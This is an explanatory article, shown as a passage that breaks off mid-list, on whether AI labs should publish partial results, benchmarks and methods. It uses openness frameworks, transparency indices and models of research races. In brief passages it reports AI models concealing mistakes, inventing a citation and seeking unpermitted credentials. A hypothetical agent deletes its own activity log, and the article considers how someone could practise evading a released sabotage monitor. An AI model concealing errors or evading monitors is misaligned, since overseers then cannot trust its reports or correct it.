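# Whether AI labs should publish partial results, shared benchmarks or methods

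## What labs can publish, to whom and when

Researchers at AI labs learn how models behave, invent techniques for training and testing them, write sets of test questions and keep records of what went wrong. Someone has to decide whether to share each of these outside the lab. Academic scientists publish by default so that others can check their work and build on it, while a company that paid for a discovery would rather not give it to its rivals. Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, work under both customs. They also handle information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information. For example, a correct account of how to get around a model's safeguards helps the engineers who repair them, but also the people who want to exploit the gap.

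Deciding what to publish is harder because a piece of work often has more than one use. Safety research aims to make models behave as intended or to detect when they do not, while capability research aims to make models able to do more, or to do it more efficiently. Techniques developed for one are often used in the other, and much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both helpful and harmful ends.

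### What there is to release

A partial result is a finding that advances a larger problem without solving it, such as a failed attempt or a proof that nobody has yet verified. Other groups can build on it or avoid repeating the failure. A method is a technique for building, training, testing or monitoring a model, described well enough for other groups to repeat it on their own models. A shared benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets several groups compare their models on equal terms. The comparison holds only while the answers stay out of training data. Once they get in, which researchers call contamination, a model may score well because it has memorized the answers. Benchmark designers therefore often keep a held-out test set, which nobody who trains the models can see.

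Measurements are a common kind of partial result that outsiders can use but, unlike other kinds, can seldom check. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in February, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. "Leads" meant that the model carries a task from a high-level prompt to a finished result while a person mainly reviews. A government can use such a figure for planning but cannot repeat the count. In the same week OpenAI released six reports of incidents involving its models, including concealing mistakes, inventing a citation and seeking credentials they had no permission to hold. Another lab can use an incident report to search its own logs for the same behaviour.

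Code lets another group rerun the work exactly, without guessing at settings the paper left out. Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, let a group run the model on its own machines and retrain it for other purposes. Once a lab releases weights, it cannot take them back. Weights alone are not enough to rebuild the model from scratch. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the software foundation Mozilla, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

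Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued that papers and data are more essential to research than code, and less dangerous to share because readers struggle to reconstruct the code from them. A neural network's results depend on fine settings and hardware. She also showed that a lab can split the code, publishing the part that defines a system's goal and withholding the part that makes it good at achieving that goal. Her argument that papers and data are safer to share has probably weakened since 2016. If a model can take a research task from prompt to result, a group with that model can turn a published description into working code with far less effort than anyone could then.

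*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists six things a developer can be open about: its source code, its science (algorithms and insights), its data, its safety techniques, the capabilities of its systems, and its goals. Most later discussion uses a similar list. Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions" and pointed out that even the most open companies of the time stopped well short of the maximum, which would include microphones in the lab so that outsiders could follow research conversations. Calling a lab "open" is not very informative without specifying what it is open about, because Bostrom's verdicts differ from item to item. He judged openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good for people now alive and for later generations, but was much less sure about source code and science, because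 openness about them could make a race between developers closer.

### Recipients and timing

The narrowest audience is the lab's own staff, but even they can spread a finding. Bostrom counted the movement of employees and interns among the important ways in which ideas spread. Other labs are the next audience. They have the models and computers to test a finding properly, but they are also the competitors who gain most from it. Evaluators can check a claim without passing on the details behind it. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access to its internal systems, can check the most. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. How much the public learns from evaluators depends on their contract with the lab. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters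 says* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Governments can compare reports from several labs and act on them with powers that no evaluator has.

Managed access is a middle option between release to these audiences and release to the general public. The lab gives sensitive material only to applicants it has checked and who have accepted its conditions. Labs have recently restricted whole models in this way. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which can find serious security flaws, to a small group of organisations so that defenders could prepare, the Turkish outlet Anews reported. In November OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).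 Labs can also share a dataset or a method this way. Managed access takes work to run, because anyone can claim to be a researcher and someone has to check.

The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and outside experts, raised that difficulty in its guidance on publishing risky research, written after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. The guidance also sets out options for timing. A lab can publish at once. It can set an embargo, a fixed delay between finishing the work and publishing it, and can announce the date so that others can prepare. It can stage the release, observing the effects of each step before taking the next. It can wait for an event, such as a sign that another group is close to the same result, or commit only to reconsidering whether to publish on a set date.

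Researchers who delay publication may lose credit for their work. The Partnership on AI suggests that they first publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the text of the paper. The string reveals nothing about the contents, but when the paper appears, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the text existed on the earlier date. Delay also harms everyone else if a competitor launches a similar system in the meantime without the safeguards that the first lab was waiting for. Delay seldom keeps a technique from determined people permanently, but it gives the lab time and reduces the number of people able to copy the work before publication.

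### One finding, many possible releases

A hypothetical case shows how these choices combine. Suppose researchers at a frontier lab find a way to train monitors, which are models that check other models' output for signs of sabotage, at a tenth of the usual cost. On two of the lab's models, the cheaper monitor catches as many planted acts of sabotage as the expensive one. On a third, it misses many of them, and the researchers don't know why. They began the work after an AI agent inside the company deleted part of its own activity log.

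If the lab published only the cost figure, other groups would know that a cheap monitor is possible, which is often enough to start them looking for one, but they couldn't check the claim or use it. If it also published the failure on the third model, readers would learn where the claim stops holding. Publishing the method would let other labs train monitors on their own logs, but it would also let others, such as a censor who sorts private messages, build cheap classifiers for their own purposes. The planted acts of sabotage could serve as a benchmark if the lab held some of them out. Other companies could learn what to search for from the account of the deleted log, but publishing it would embarrass this one. If the lab released the monitor's weights, a small firm could install it the same afternoon, but someone who wanted to evade it could practise against a private copy until nothing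 triggered an alarm.

The lab can also choose who receives each part and when. It might send the method and the test cases today to the safety teams of two competitors, under a confidentiality agreement. Those teams could try the method on other models and might explain the third failure within weeks, though university researchers would hear nothing. An embedded evaluator could publicly confirm the tenfold saving while the lab kept the method private. The lab could publish the paper after a three-month embargo, install the monitor on its own systems in the meantime, and never release the weights. It could also publish in stages, starting with the figure and the failure, then the method once another lab has reproduced it, and finally the test cases without the held-out part.

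The lab could also publish nothing. That would be caution if the researchers feared the evasion problem, although this fear is a much stronger reason to withhold the weights than the cost figure. If the company kept quiet because cheap monitoring had become a selling point, it would be safety hoarding, the withholding of useful safety research for commercial or reputational reasons. The two would look identical to outsiders. The Partnership on AI's warning scenarios include a company that uses responsible publication as a pretext for protecting its intellectual property.

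Whenever the risk is unclear, it makes sense to start with a narrow release, because a lab can widen a release later but can hardly narrow it. That isn't a reason to keep the release narrow, since every month of delay leaves other labs paying ten times as much for monitors or going without them.

### From open publication to the GPT-4 report

In the 2010s the large companies published a great deal. Bostrom described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu who regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, sometimes with the source code. The companies allowed this partly to help them recruit, because researchers build their reputations on published work and prefer employers who let them publish. The usual cautionary example is the architecture beneath today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The AI ethicist Mohamed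 Abdalla told 许 (2026) that nobody paid Google for it, although the company had patented parts of it. His remark appears in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report on how little AI start-ups publish.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was the clearest break from earlier publishing practice. OpenAI stated that GPT-4 was a Transformer (an architecture from 2017), trained to predict the next token, or fragment of text, on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It withheld the model's size and further details of the architecture, as well as the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" but did not say which reason applied to which detail.

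The report did describe how OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's final loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average error in predicting the next token of held-out text. Its researchers fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's loss. Here C is training compute and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The plot sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so it shows how loss changes with compute without revealing how much OpenAI used. OpenAI also disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, had accidentally entered the training data, and it dropped that score. It released its software for running benchmarks and promised further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific value. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI was fairly open about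 capabilities but closed about most of the science.

Two Stanford projects have tried to measure what followed. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on what each discloses about its flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the inputs to the model (data, computing, methods), 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. Two team members scored every indicator separately, agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then reply, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

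| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 40.69 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. On the 34 indicators about inputs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 points. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders cannot judge contamination. This third edition was still the latest as of October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

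The fall from 58 should be read with caution because the two averages come from different tests. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, altered 36 and left 9 unchanged, and they deliberately made several harder. Measures that stayed comparable give better evidence that companies are disclosing less. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the team approached filed a report on their own practices; a year later 7 of 23 did. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

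The second project, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counts notable models from a list that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand for technical advance, historical significance or citations. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and made the code open source for 4. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. Because the list is selective, the figures describe prominent models and not the whole field. Neither project measures how much safety research a lab publishes, so a company could score badly on both and still publish useful papers regularly.

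Counts of papers miss what labs publish in other forms. In a preprint, the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and his team searched for publications led by researchers at 317 AI companies valued at over a billion dollars. More than half of the companies had none, and OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of all citations. The team did not count blog posts or technical reports, where many labs now put their findings.

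By late 2026, the question of what to publish extended to models that might never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen sources spoke about a widening gap between the power of AI and human control of it. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so most of what they know about it will be what the lab chooses to publish.

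### The order of the questions

The Partnership on AI's recommended questions include two about regret: if in a year you regretted publishing, why would that be, and if you regretted not publishing, why? Asking both helps a lab avoid counting only one kind of mistake. A lab does best to consider the benefit first, because a result that would help nobody is not worth even a small risk, and to choose the form of release only once it knows which harm it is trying to avoid.

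1. How much work would publication save other groups, and how soon would they find the result anyway?
2. Would it draw them all towards one approach, at the expense of others worth trying?
3. What would competitors gain, and how would they use it?
4. Could someone use the result to do harm, and does it help defenders more?
5. If the result is unfinished, what must the lab write down so that others can rely on it?
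6. How much of a method do other groups need in order to apply it?
7. If the lab releases a benchmark, how will it keep the scores meaningful?
8. Who should receive the work, on what date, and what does the law require or forbid?

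## Estimating how much a shared partial result speeds up research

When a lab publishes a partial result, groups still working on the same question can stop, and every group can start on the next one. How much time this saves depends on how many groups are working on the question, how far apart in time they would have reached their own answers, and how quickly they can use another group's result. Labs rarely know these numbers precisely, but a simple model still shows how they combine and why the leading lab may prefer not to publish.

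### Two labs and two stages

Suppose two labs want to solve a two-stage problem, and neither can start the second stage without the answer to the first. The first stage might be working out why a model hides its mistakes, and the second might be training it to report them. Each stage takes a lab one year on average, with exponential waiting times, so a lab has the same chance of success in any given week however long it has been trying.

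If the labs share, both work on stage one until either solves it. Two independent labs succeed at twice the rate of one, so the first solution arrives after half a year on average. The successful lab publishes its result and both move to stage two, which takes another half a year on average, so the average total is 1.00 years.

If they don't share, the first solution to stage one still arrives after half a year, but only the leader can move on. The leader now works on stage two while the follower continues with stage one. The next success comes after another half a year on average, and it is equally likely to come from either lab. If it comes from the leader, the problem is solved. If it comes from the follower, that lab has only repeated stage one, and the two labs need a further half a year on average to finish stage two. The average total is therefore

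0.5 + 0.5 + (1/2 × 0.5) = 1.25 years.

Sharing saves three months on average, all of it in cases where the follower would otherwise repeat a stage the leader has already solved.

The same calculation works for any number of labs. The probability that a lab working alone has not finished by time t is (1 + t)e^(−t), the chance that it has had at most one success. The probability that none of n labs has finished is [(1 + t)e^(−t)]^n, and the area under that curve is the average time to the first finish. With sharing, each stage takes 1/n years on average, so the total is 2/n years.

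| Labs | Average years to first finish, no sharing | With sharing | Lab-years of work, no sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

Labs that share partial results spend a combined average of two lab-years on the problem, however many labs there are. Without sharing, the total rises with every lab that joins, and at ten labs, sharing would have avoided more than half of the work.

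Sharing also makes the finishing date easier to predict. For two labs that share, each stage has a variance of 0.25, so the total variance is 0.50. Without sharing, the variance is 0.69, which is the mean squared finishing time of 2.25 minus the square of the mean, 1.25. Sharing therefore reduces the standard deviation from about ten months to eight and a half.

Sharing partial results speeds up longer projects more. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, considered n equally able researchers and a chain of m stages that each take one researcher one unit of time on average. With sharing, the chain takes m/n units on average. Without it, the first researcher to finish must complete every stage alone, so the time grows in proportion to m unless the chain is very short compared with the number of researchers.

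### What the saving depends on

The time saved depends mostly on how random the waiting times are. If each stage took exactly a year and both labs started together, they would solve stage one on the same day, and sharing would save nothing. A shared result should therefore save others a lot of time if it came from a lucky experiment or an unusual idea, and much less if it came from steady work that every competent lab does at about the same pace.

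Another simplification is that the follower can use the published answer immediately. Real labs have to read the paper, reproduce the result on their own models and fit it into their own software. If this takes the follower three months on average, again with exponential waiting times, the average total with sharing rises from 1.00 to 1.10 years. The saving shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15 years, a loss of two fifths. Working code shortens this delay, so a result published with it is worth more to other labs.

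The estimate also assumes that the shared result is correct and that labs lose nothing by following the same route. Both assumptions favour sharing, because an error in an early result would mislead every lab that built on it, and shared results can reduce the variety of approaches.

Publishing a failed attempt can save other labs time, just as publishing a success can. If a lab needs three months to find out that a training method doesn't work, and four other labs would have tried the same method, a short note about the failure saves those four labs up to a year of work in total. The note gives competitors little that they could turn into a product.

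### Why the leader may keep quiet

If the lab that has just solved stage one publishes its result, both labs start stage two together and the leader has a 1/2 chance of winning the final prize. If it keeps the result secret, it has a 1/2 chance of finishing stage two before the follower solves stage one. Otherwise the two labs are level and the leader still wins half the time, so its total chance is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. Publishing therefore reduces the leader's expected winnings by a quarter of the prize, and publication itself must be worth at least that much to make up for the loss.

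The leader needs more credit to make publishing worthwhile if it can keep quiet now and still claim credit for stage one later. Let R be the credit for stage one and V the final prize, and assume that the follower publishes stage one as soon as it solves it. A leader that publishes gets R + V/2 on average. A leader that keeps quiet gets both rewards if it finishes stage two before the follower solves stage one. Otherwise it loses R and competes for V on equal terms, so its average reward is (R + V)/2 + V/4. Publishing is therefore worthwhile only if R is at least half of V.

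The invention of the laser shows both a benefit and a risk of publishing a partial result. Boyer (2014), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, recounts how Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes worked out the principle of the laser in 1958, then published it and applied for a patent before they had built one. A few months later a rival, Gould, filed a similar application, and the patent office refused it because theirs had come first. But their paper also started a race among American laboratories, and Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in May 1960. Boyer thinks the community got its laser sooner because of their paper. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how long it would have taken otherwise.

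### When credit is enough to make sharing pay

Boyer modeled the choice with two equally able scientists working through a chain of steps. In each period, a scientist has some probability of completing the next step. Whoever publishes a step first gets the credit for it, and the other scientist can then continue from the same point. If all steps are equally hard and equally rewarded, a selfish scientist does better by publishing each step immediately than by saving everything for the end. This holds for any level of difficulty and any number of steps.

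The result changes when the last step pays more. With two steps, worth v1 and v2, the scientist should hold back the first if

v2 > v1 × (2 − p)/(1 − p).

When research is hard and p is close to zero, the limit is v2 = 2v1, as in the two-lab example. At p = 0.1 it is 2.1 times v1, and at p = 0.5 it is three times v1. A similar rule applies to difficulty. If both steps earn the same reward but the second is more than about twice as easy, the scientist should keep the first result secret and collect both rewards. Boyer points out that secrecy does less damage in this second case, because the easy step will soon be finished and both results published.

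Boyer's assumptions partly exaggerate how much a team loses by publishing. A real team keeps some know-how that isn't in the paper, so its competitors don't catch up completely. But he compared only two plans, publishing everything immediately or nothing until the end, and each scientist had to choose one at the start. He notes that his main result does not hold against every strategy, for example one that reacts to what the other scientist does.

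Banerjee and colleagues allowed any number of researchers with different abilities, and let them choose how long to delay. They asked what rewards would make immediate sharing the best reply for each researcher when everyone else shares. For a chain of stages, it is enough that for every earlier stage u and later stage v

(R_u × s_u)/(R_v × s_v) ≥ α.

Here R is the reward for a stage and s is its simplicity, meaning how quickly people solve it. The number α is the most able researcher's share of everyone's total ability. In practice, making the rewards roughly proportional to difficulty is enough.

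With two equal labs, α is 1/2, which gives the same threshold as before. With five equal labs, α is 1/5, so if the stages are equally difficult, the first needs to earn only a fifth as much as the last. Sharing is easier in a crowded field because a lab with many competitors can't expect to stay ahead for long. If one lab has 60% of the field's ability, the first stage has to earn 60% as much as the last for that lab to share willingly. The strongest lab is therefore the hardest to persuade to share, and it is also the most likely to have something worth sharing.

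The condition makes sharing stable once everyone shares, but a field in which everyone keeps quiet may be stable too. Banerjee and colleagues show that a group can move the field towards sharing by committing to share in advance, if the group is at least as able as any single outsider and rewards are proportional to difficulty. They compare this with the Polymath project, in which a core group of mathematicians committed to working in the open and others then joined.

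Sharing partial results also may not be enough to make research as fast as possible. When people could work on several stages of a project in parallel, the rewards can draw everyone to the same stage, which wastes time if the researchers have different strengths. In one example with ten specialists and ten tasks, the project takes 5 units of time on average when everyone works on the same task, but would take at most 2.9 if each specialist did their own.

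### When sharing makes a competitor drop out

In both models everyone stays in the race until the end, but in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) researchers can leave. Before each stage, they decide whether the expected reward justifies preparing for that stage and putting other work aside.

In the example, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, have 10 and 6 units of "scientific capital", which covers both skill and resources. The two stages are equally difficult and carry rewards of 60 and 30. Once somebody has published stage one, Elton has a 6/16 chance of winning the 30, an expected reward of 11.25. He would lose 5.6 by putting aside other work and 6 by preparing for stage two, so taking part would leave him about 0.4 worse off. He drops out and Daniela finishes alone. If only the complete solution earned credit, the combined reward of 90 would keep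 them both working to the end.

With these numbers, the solution takes 2.44 units of time on average when researchers publish partial results and 2.31 when they don't, so sharing delays it by about 5%. The delay is sensitive to the cost of preparing for stage two. If that cost is 5 instead of 6, Elton stays and sharing brings the average down to 1.88.

Bergstrom and colleagues also report that social welfare, meaning the benefits to society minus the costs, falls from 55.28 without sharing to 51.03 with it. The first figure is doubtful, because their stated inputs give about 45 once the calculation includes what both researchers spend on preparation. With that correction, Elton's extra work in the case without sharing costs society more than it gains from the slightly earlier solution. The example shows that sharing can slow a project down, but it does not establish that sharing leaves society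 worse off.

*“Open” Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports an experiment in computational biology that compared disclosing intermediate solutions with disclosing only finished ones. Intermediate disclosure efficiently steered people towards improving existing solutions, but participation was higher when only finished solutions were disclosed.

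Elton's position resembles that of a small AI lab, which may contribute a good idea to the first stage of a problem even though it could never afford the large training run needed for the last. If a frontier lab publishes the first stage, the small lab may reasonably decide that it can't win the second. It might still use the published result for something else, a possibility that Bergstrom and colleagues leave out.

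### Evidence from the human genome

These models can predict the direction of an effect but not its size. The best measurement comes from human genome sequencing, where two organisations released the same kind of data under different rules.

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990. From 1996 its laboratories followed the Bermuda rules, which required them to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. The previous American policy had allowed six months. Laboratories that broke the rules could expect to suffer for it in later grant reviews, so the funders gave them an incentive to share that scientific credit alone might not have.

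The company Celera started its own sequencing in 1999 and released a draft in 2001. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. Companies had to pay for access and negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery based on the data. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, and by 2003 the project had done this for every gene in Celera's draft.

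Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, followed 27,882 genes, 1,682 of which Celera had restricted for a time. She counted the scientific papers linking each gene to a trait or disease and checked whether laboratories offered a diagnostic test based on it.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers | 1.2 | 2.1 |
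| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3% | 5.4% |

The raw gap is over 40%, but Celera's genes might have been less promising. Williams therefore also tested whether research on the same gene increased once the restriction ended, and whether genes restricted for longer attracted less work than those restricted briefly. The second comparison is more convincing than the raw gap because, among Celera's genes, signs of a gene's likely value did not predict when the public project would reach it. Across her methods, Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

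The effect lasted strikingly long. No restriction ran for more than about two years, and everybody knew that the data would soon be free, yet the difference was still visible in 2009. One likely reason is that early papers attract further papers, so a gene that researchers ignored at first remained less studied. Williams also cites a study by Murray and colleagues of genetically engineered mice, which found that citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20 to 40% after DuPont's restrictions ended.

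The estimate could be too low for an AI lab that publishes nothing. Academics could read Celera's data and work with them, so such a lab probably holds back more follow-on research than Celera did. The estimate could also be too high, because a finding about one lab's model may not carry over to another's, while a gene sequence is equally useful to everyone who has it.

Williams took Celera's entry as given when measuring the effect of the restrictions, and did not judge whether that entry was good overall. After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers thought Celera was the reason. If Celera entered because it expected to sell the data, some of the harm from the restrictions was necessary to get the genome sooner. A frontier lab could make the same argument for keeping a method secret, since the income from it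 pays for more research.

Rising standards for a finished paper can also keep results private for longer, even when nobody intends to hide them. *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* (Vale, 2015) compared papers from 1984 and 2014 in three leading journals and found two to four times as many data panels in the later ones. At Vale's own university, recent doctoral graduates had taken 1.3 years longer to publish their first paper as lead author than those of the 1980s. The sample was small, and Vale did not measure how the delay affected other researchers.

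He contrasts this with the discovery of the structure of DNA, which was published in stages. James Watson and Francis Crick published their model in April 1953 and, in May, their ideas about how DNA copies itself. The experiment that gave those ideas strong support followed in 1958. If they had waited for it, other scientists would have lost five years in which to test the idea.

### Where AI labs differ from scientists

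Scientists earn credit for each stage they publish, but a frontier lab earns most of its money at the last stage, when it sells a product. Banerjee and colleagues consider the extreme case in which only the last stage is rewarded, where every participant does best by sharing nothing until the end. A lab whose partial result leads towards a better product is close to that case.

According to an article by the business school IESE, publishing helps companies recruit, build a reputation with academics, sell their technology, and raise their share price. Investors particularly value peer-reviewed papers because independent experts have checked them. Blog posts and unreviewed technical reports offer less assurance. To outweigh the loss in the two-lab example, these benefits together would have to be worth at least a quarter of the final prize, which is a large amount when the prize is a leading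 position in the AI market.

*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2008) models a research contest between a leading innovator and a rival. In the model, the leader becomes more secretive the more the rival can learn from a disclosure. The leader may also disclose a promising result to make the rival give up. When labs compete commercially, a lab's decision to publish is therefore weak evidence that the result will help others, since the lab has the most reason to keep its most useful results secret.

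The value of secrecy depends on how much more a lab gains from coming first than from coming second. In the two-lab example, secrecy raises the leader's chance of coming first by a quarter, so it is worth a quarter of that difference. The difference could be enormous for a more efficient way to train large models, but it may be small for a better method of detecting sabotage, because few customers choose a model for its internal monitoring. A modest gain in reputation would then be enough to make publication worthwhile. Labs should therefore have a stronger incentive to share safety research than capability research, except where a safety method also makes the product cheaper or better.

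Labs could also agree to share. Two equal labs each win half the time whether both share or both keep quiet, but the answer arrives three months sooner if they share. The agreement is unstable because a lab that secretly withheld its results while the other kept publishing would raise its chance of winning to 5/8, so each lab needs some way to check on the other. A lab that works twice as fast as its competitor wins 74% of the time if both keep quiet but 67% if both share, so it would need some other reason to sign, such as a concern that its competitor's models are unsafe.

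A lab can use the same reasoning to estimate the benefit of sharing a particular result. Suppose four other labs are looking for the cheap method of training monitors from the earlier hypothetical case, and each is a year away on average. If none of them would publish it, they will spend an average of four lab-years in total finding it again. If the first to succeed would publish, all four can stop after three months on average, having spent one lab-year. Publishing now would therefore save between one and four lab-years, minus the time the labs need to adopt the method. The saving is largest when the other labs are likely to keep the method to themselves.

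If nobody else is looking for the method, publishing it prevents no duplicated work. Publishing may still be valuable, because labs that would never have developed a cheap monitor can start using one. The estimate then depends on how many of those labs would adopt the monitor, which the publishing lab can find out by asking their safety teams beforehand.

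## Estimating the effect on the variety of approaches

Sharing a partial result saves other labs from repeating the work, but it can lead them to abandon alternatives. Labs move toward approaches with published successes and away from those with published failures. This helps if the results are right. If a result is misleading, or if a slower approach would eventually have worked better, the field may settle on an approach too soon and stop collecting the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

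Fields often need several approaches for a while because nobody can tell in advance which will work best. Boudreau and Lakhani cite the example of aircraft designers, who pursued at least four kinds of landing gear in parallel before settling on retractable wheels. Before publishing, a lab should therefore estimate how many approaches other groups are trying now and how many they would still be trying once it has published.

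### Ten labs and one new method

Suppose ten labs are testing a new way to train models to report their own mistakes. Every lab knows from long experience that the old method succeeds in 50% of trials. The new one succeeds in 55%, but nobody knows that yet. Each lab runs ten trials and drops the new method if fewer than half succeed.

A lab that relies on its own ten trials has a 26% chance of dropping the better method. If the labs keep their results to themselves, on average two or three of the ten will drop it, and the chance that all ten do is 0.26 to the tenth power, or about 1.5 in a million. If they pool their results, they all make the same decision from 100 trials. There is about a 13% chance that fewer than 50 of those trials succeed and every lab drops the method.

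Pooling also helps protect labs against the opposite mistake of continuing with a method that is actually worse. The table also includes the case in which the new method succeeds only 45% of the time.

| True success rate of the new method | How labs decide | Average share of labs that decide wrongly | Chance that all ten decide wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Separately | 26% | 0.00015% |
| 55% | On pooled results | 13% | 13% |
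| 45% | Separately | 50% | 0.09% |
| 45% | On pooled results | 18% | 18% |

In both cases, the average lab does better when labs pool their results, but they then all make the same mistakes, so no lab is left to discover them.

Because the example stops after one round, it makes these mistakes look more permanent than they would be. Seven or eight of the separate labs are still testing the better method, and after a few more rounds they would have strong evidence for it. The labs that gave up could then return to it, but only if the others published. The example also applies the same rule to every lab, although a lab that had invested heavily in the new method would probably want more than one bad batch before giving up. And it assumes that labs report failures as readily as successes. If they published only their good batches, a worthless method could survive for a long time.

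With 100 trials per lab instead of ten, a lab on its own would still drop the better method 13% of the time, but ten labs that pooled their results would do so less than 0.1% of the time. Early sharing is therefore most dangerous when the shared results come from few trials, which is common in AI if each trial is an expensive training run.

### An experiment with open and closed groups

Boudreau and Lakhani ran their computational biology experiment on TopCoder, an online platform where programmers compete to solve problems. Harvard Medical School supplied the task, which was to write a program that works out which gene segments make up each of 100,000 genetic sequences, as accurately and quickly as possible. The platform scored every submission automatically. The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries. Slightly under half were professionals, and the rest were students. The researchers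 assigned them at random to three groups of 244 or 245, matched for skill.

Each group worked for two weeks under a different rule. Members of the closed group could see one another's scores, but not the programs behind them. Members of the open group could read and reuse every program as soon as it was submitted. The mixed group followed the closed rule for the first week and the open rule for the second, when members could also read everything from the first week. Prizes went to the people who wrote the five best programs, but in the open group half of the money went to people whose earlier work the winners said they had used.

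Three experts then read all 654 programs and noted which of ten basic techniques each one used. They counted every distinct combination as one approach.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile of final scores | 47 | 61 | 94 |
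| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Fewer people took part in the open group, and they worked less. Those who submitted anything sent in three programs each on average and reported 10 hours of work, compared with seven programs and 14 hours in the closed group. More than 40 people looked at others' programs but never submitted their own, perhaps because they saw that they couldn't catch up. The prizes may also explain some of the difference, since the reward for the best finished program was half as large in the open group.

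The open group tried 30% fewer approaches and concentrated on the promising ones. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked approaches by the best score anyone achieved with them, and every program from the open group used one from the top half. It is harder to say how much of the narrowing came from people following one another, because a group that submits a third as many programs will probably try fewer approaches anyway. The open group tried more approaches per program submitted than the closed group. But its individual members tried slightly fewer, 1.7 instead of 2.0, which suggests some of them were following others.

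Despite this narrower search, the open group produced the best program by a wide margin. Its members could see which approaches scored well and start from working code. Of the 33 people who submitted programs, 30 read other people's, averaging 34 each, mostly in the first week. In the closed group, people spent much of their effort on weak approaches because they couldn't see what the leaders were doing. The open group's success depended on the automatic score, which reliably measured how good each program was, so the group converged on a good approach. The stronger participants benefited, but the open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's.

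Boudreau and Lakhani tested each rule only once, and they warn against assuming that openness would improve performance elsewhere. AI research sometimes resembles their contest. For example, a lab trying to speed up training can quickly tell whether somebody else's trick works by measuring the time saved. But there is no such measure for work on stopping models from concealing mistakes, because a model that has stopped may look the same as one that has become better at concealing them. An early result in this kind of work is therefore more likely to mislead everybody.

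### How shared results can end a search too early

Zollman asked in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) what happens when early results are unreliable and scientists learn about a method only by using it. He began with four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think the new treatment is probably better, so only they try it.

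The new treatment is better, but both researchers get a discouraging result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, everyone who hears of such a result should multiply their odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6. The most optimistic researcher started with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. After two discouraging results her odds are 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. The others are even more doubtful, so all four use the old treatment and learn nothing more about the new one. The chance of two such results in a row is 16% when the new treatment is better. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have continued with the new treatment.

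Zollman turned this into a simulation, based on a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It works as follows.

1. Each researcher starts with a random belief, between 0 and 1, that the new method is better. In fact it is.
2. Researchers whose belief is above 0.5 use the new method, and the others use the old one.
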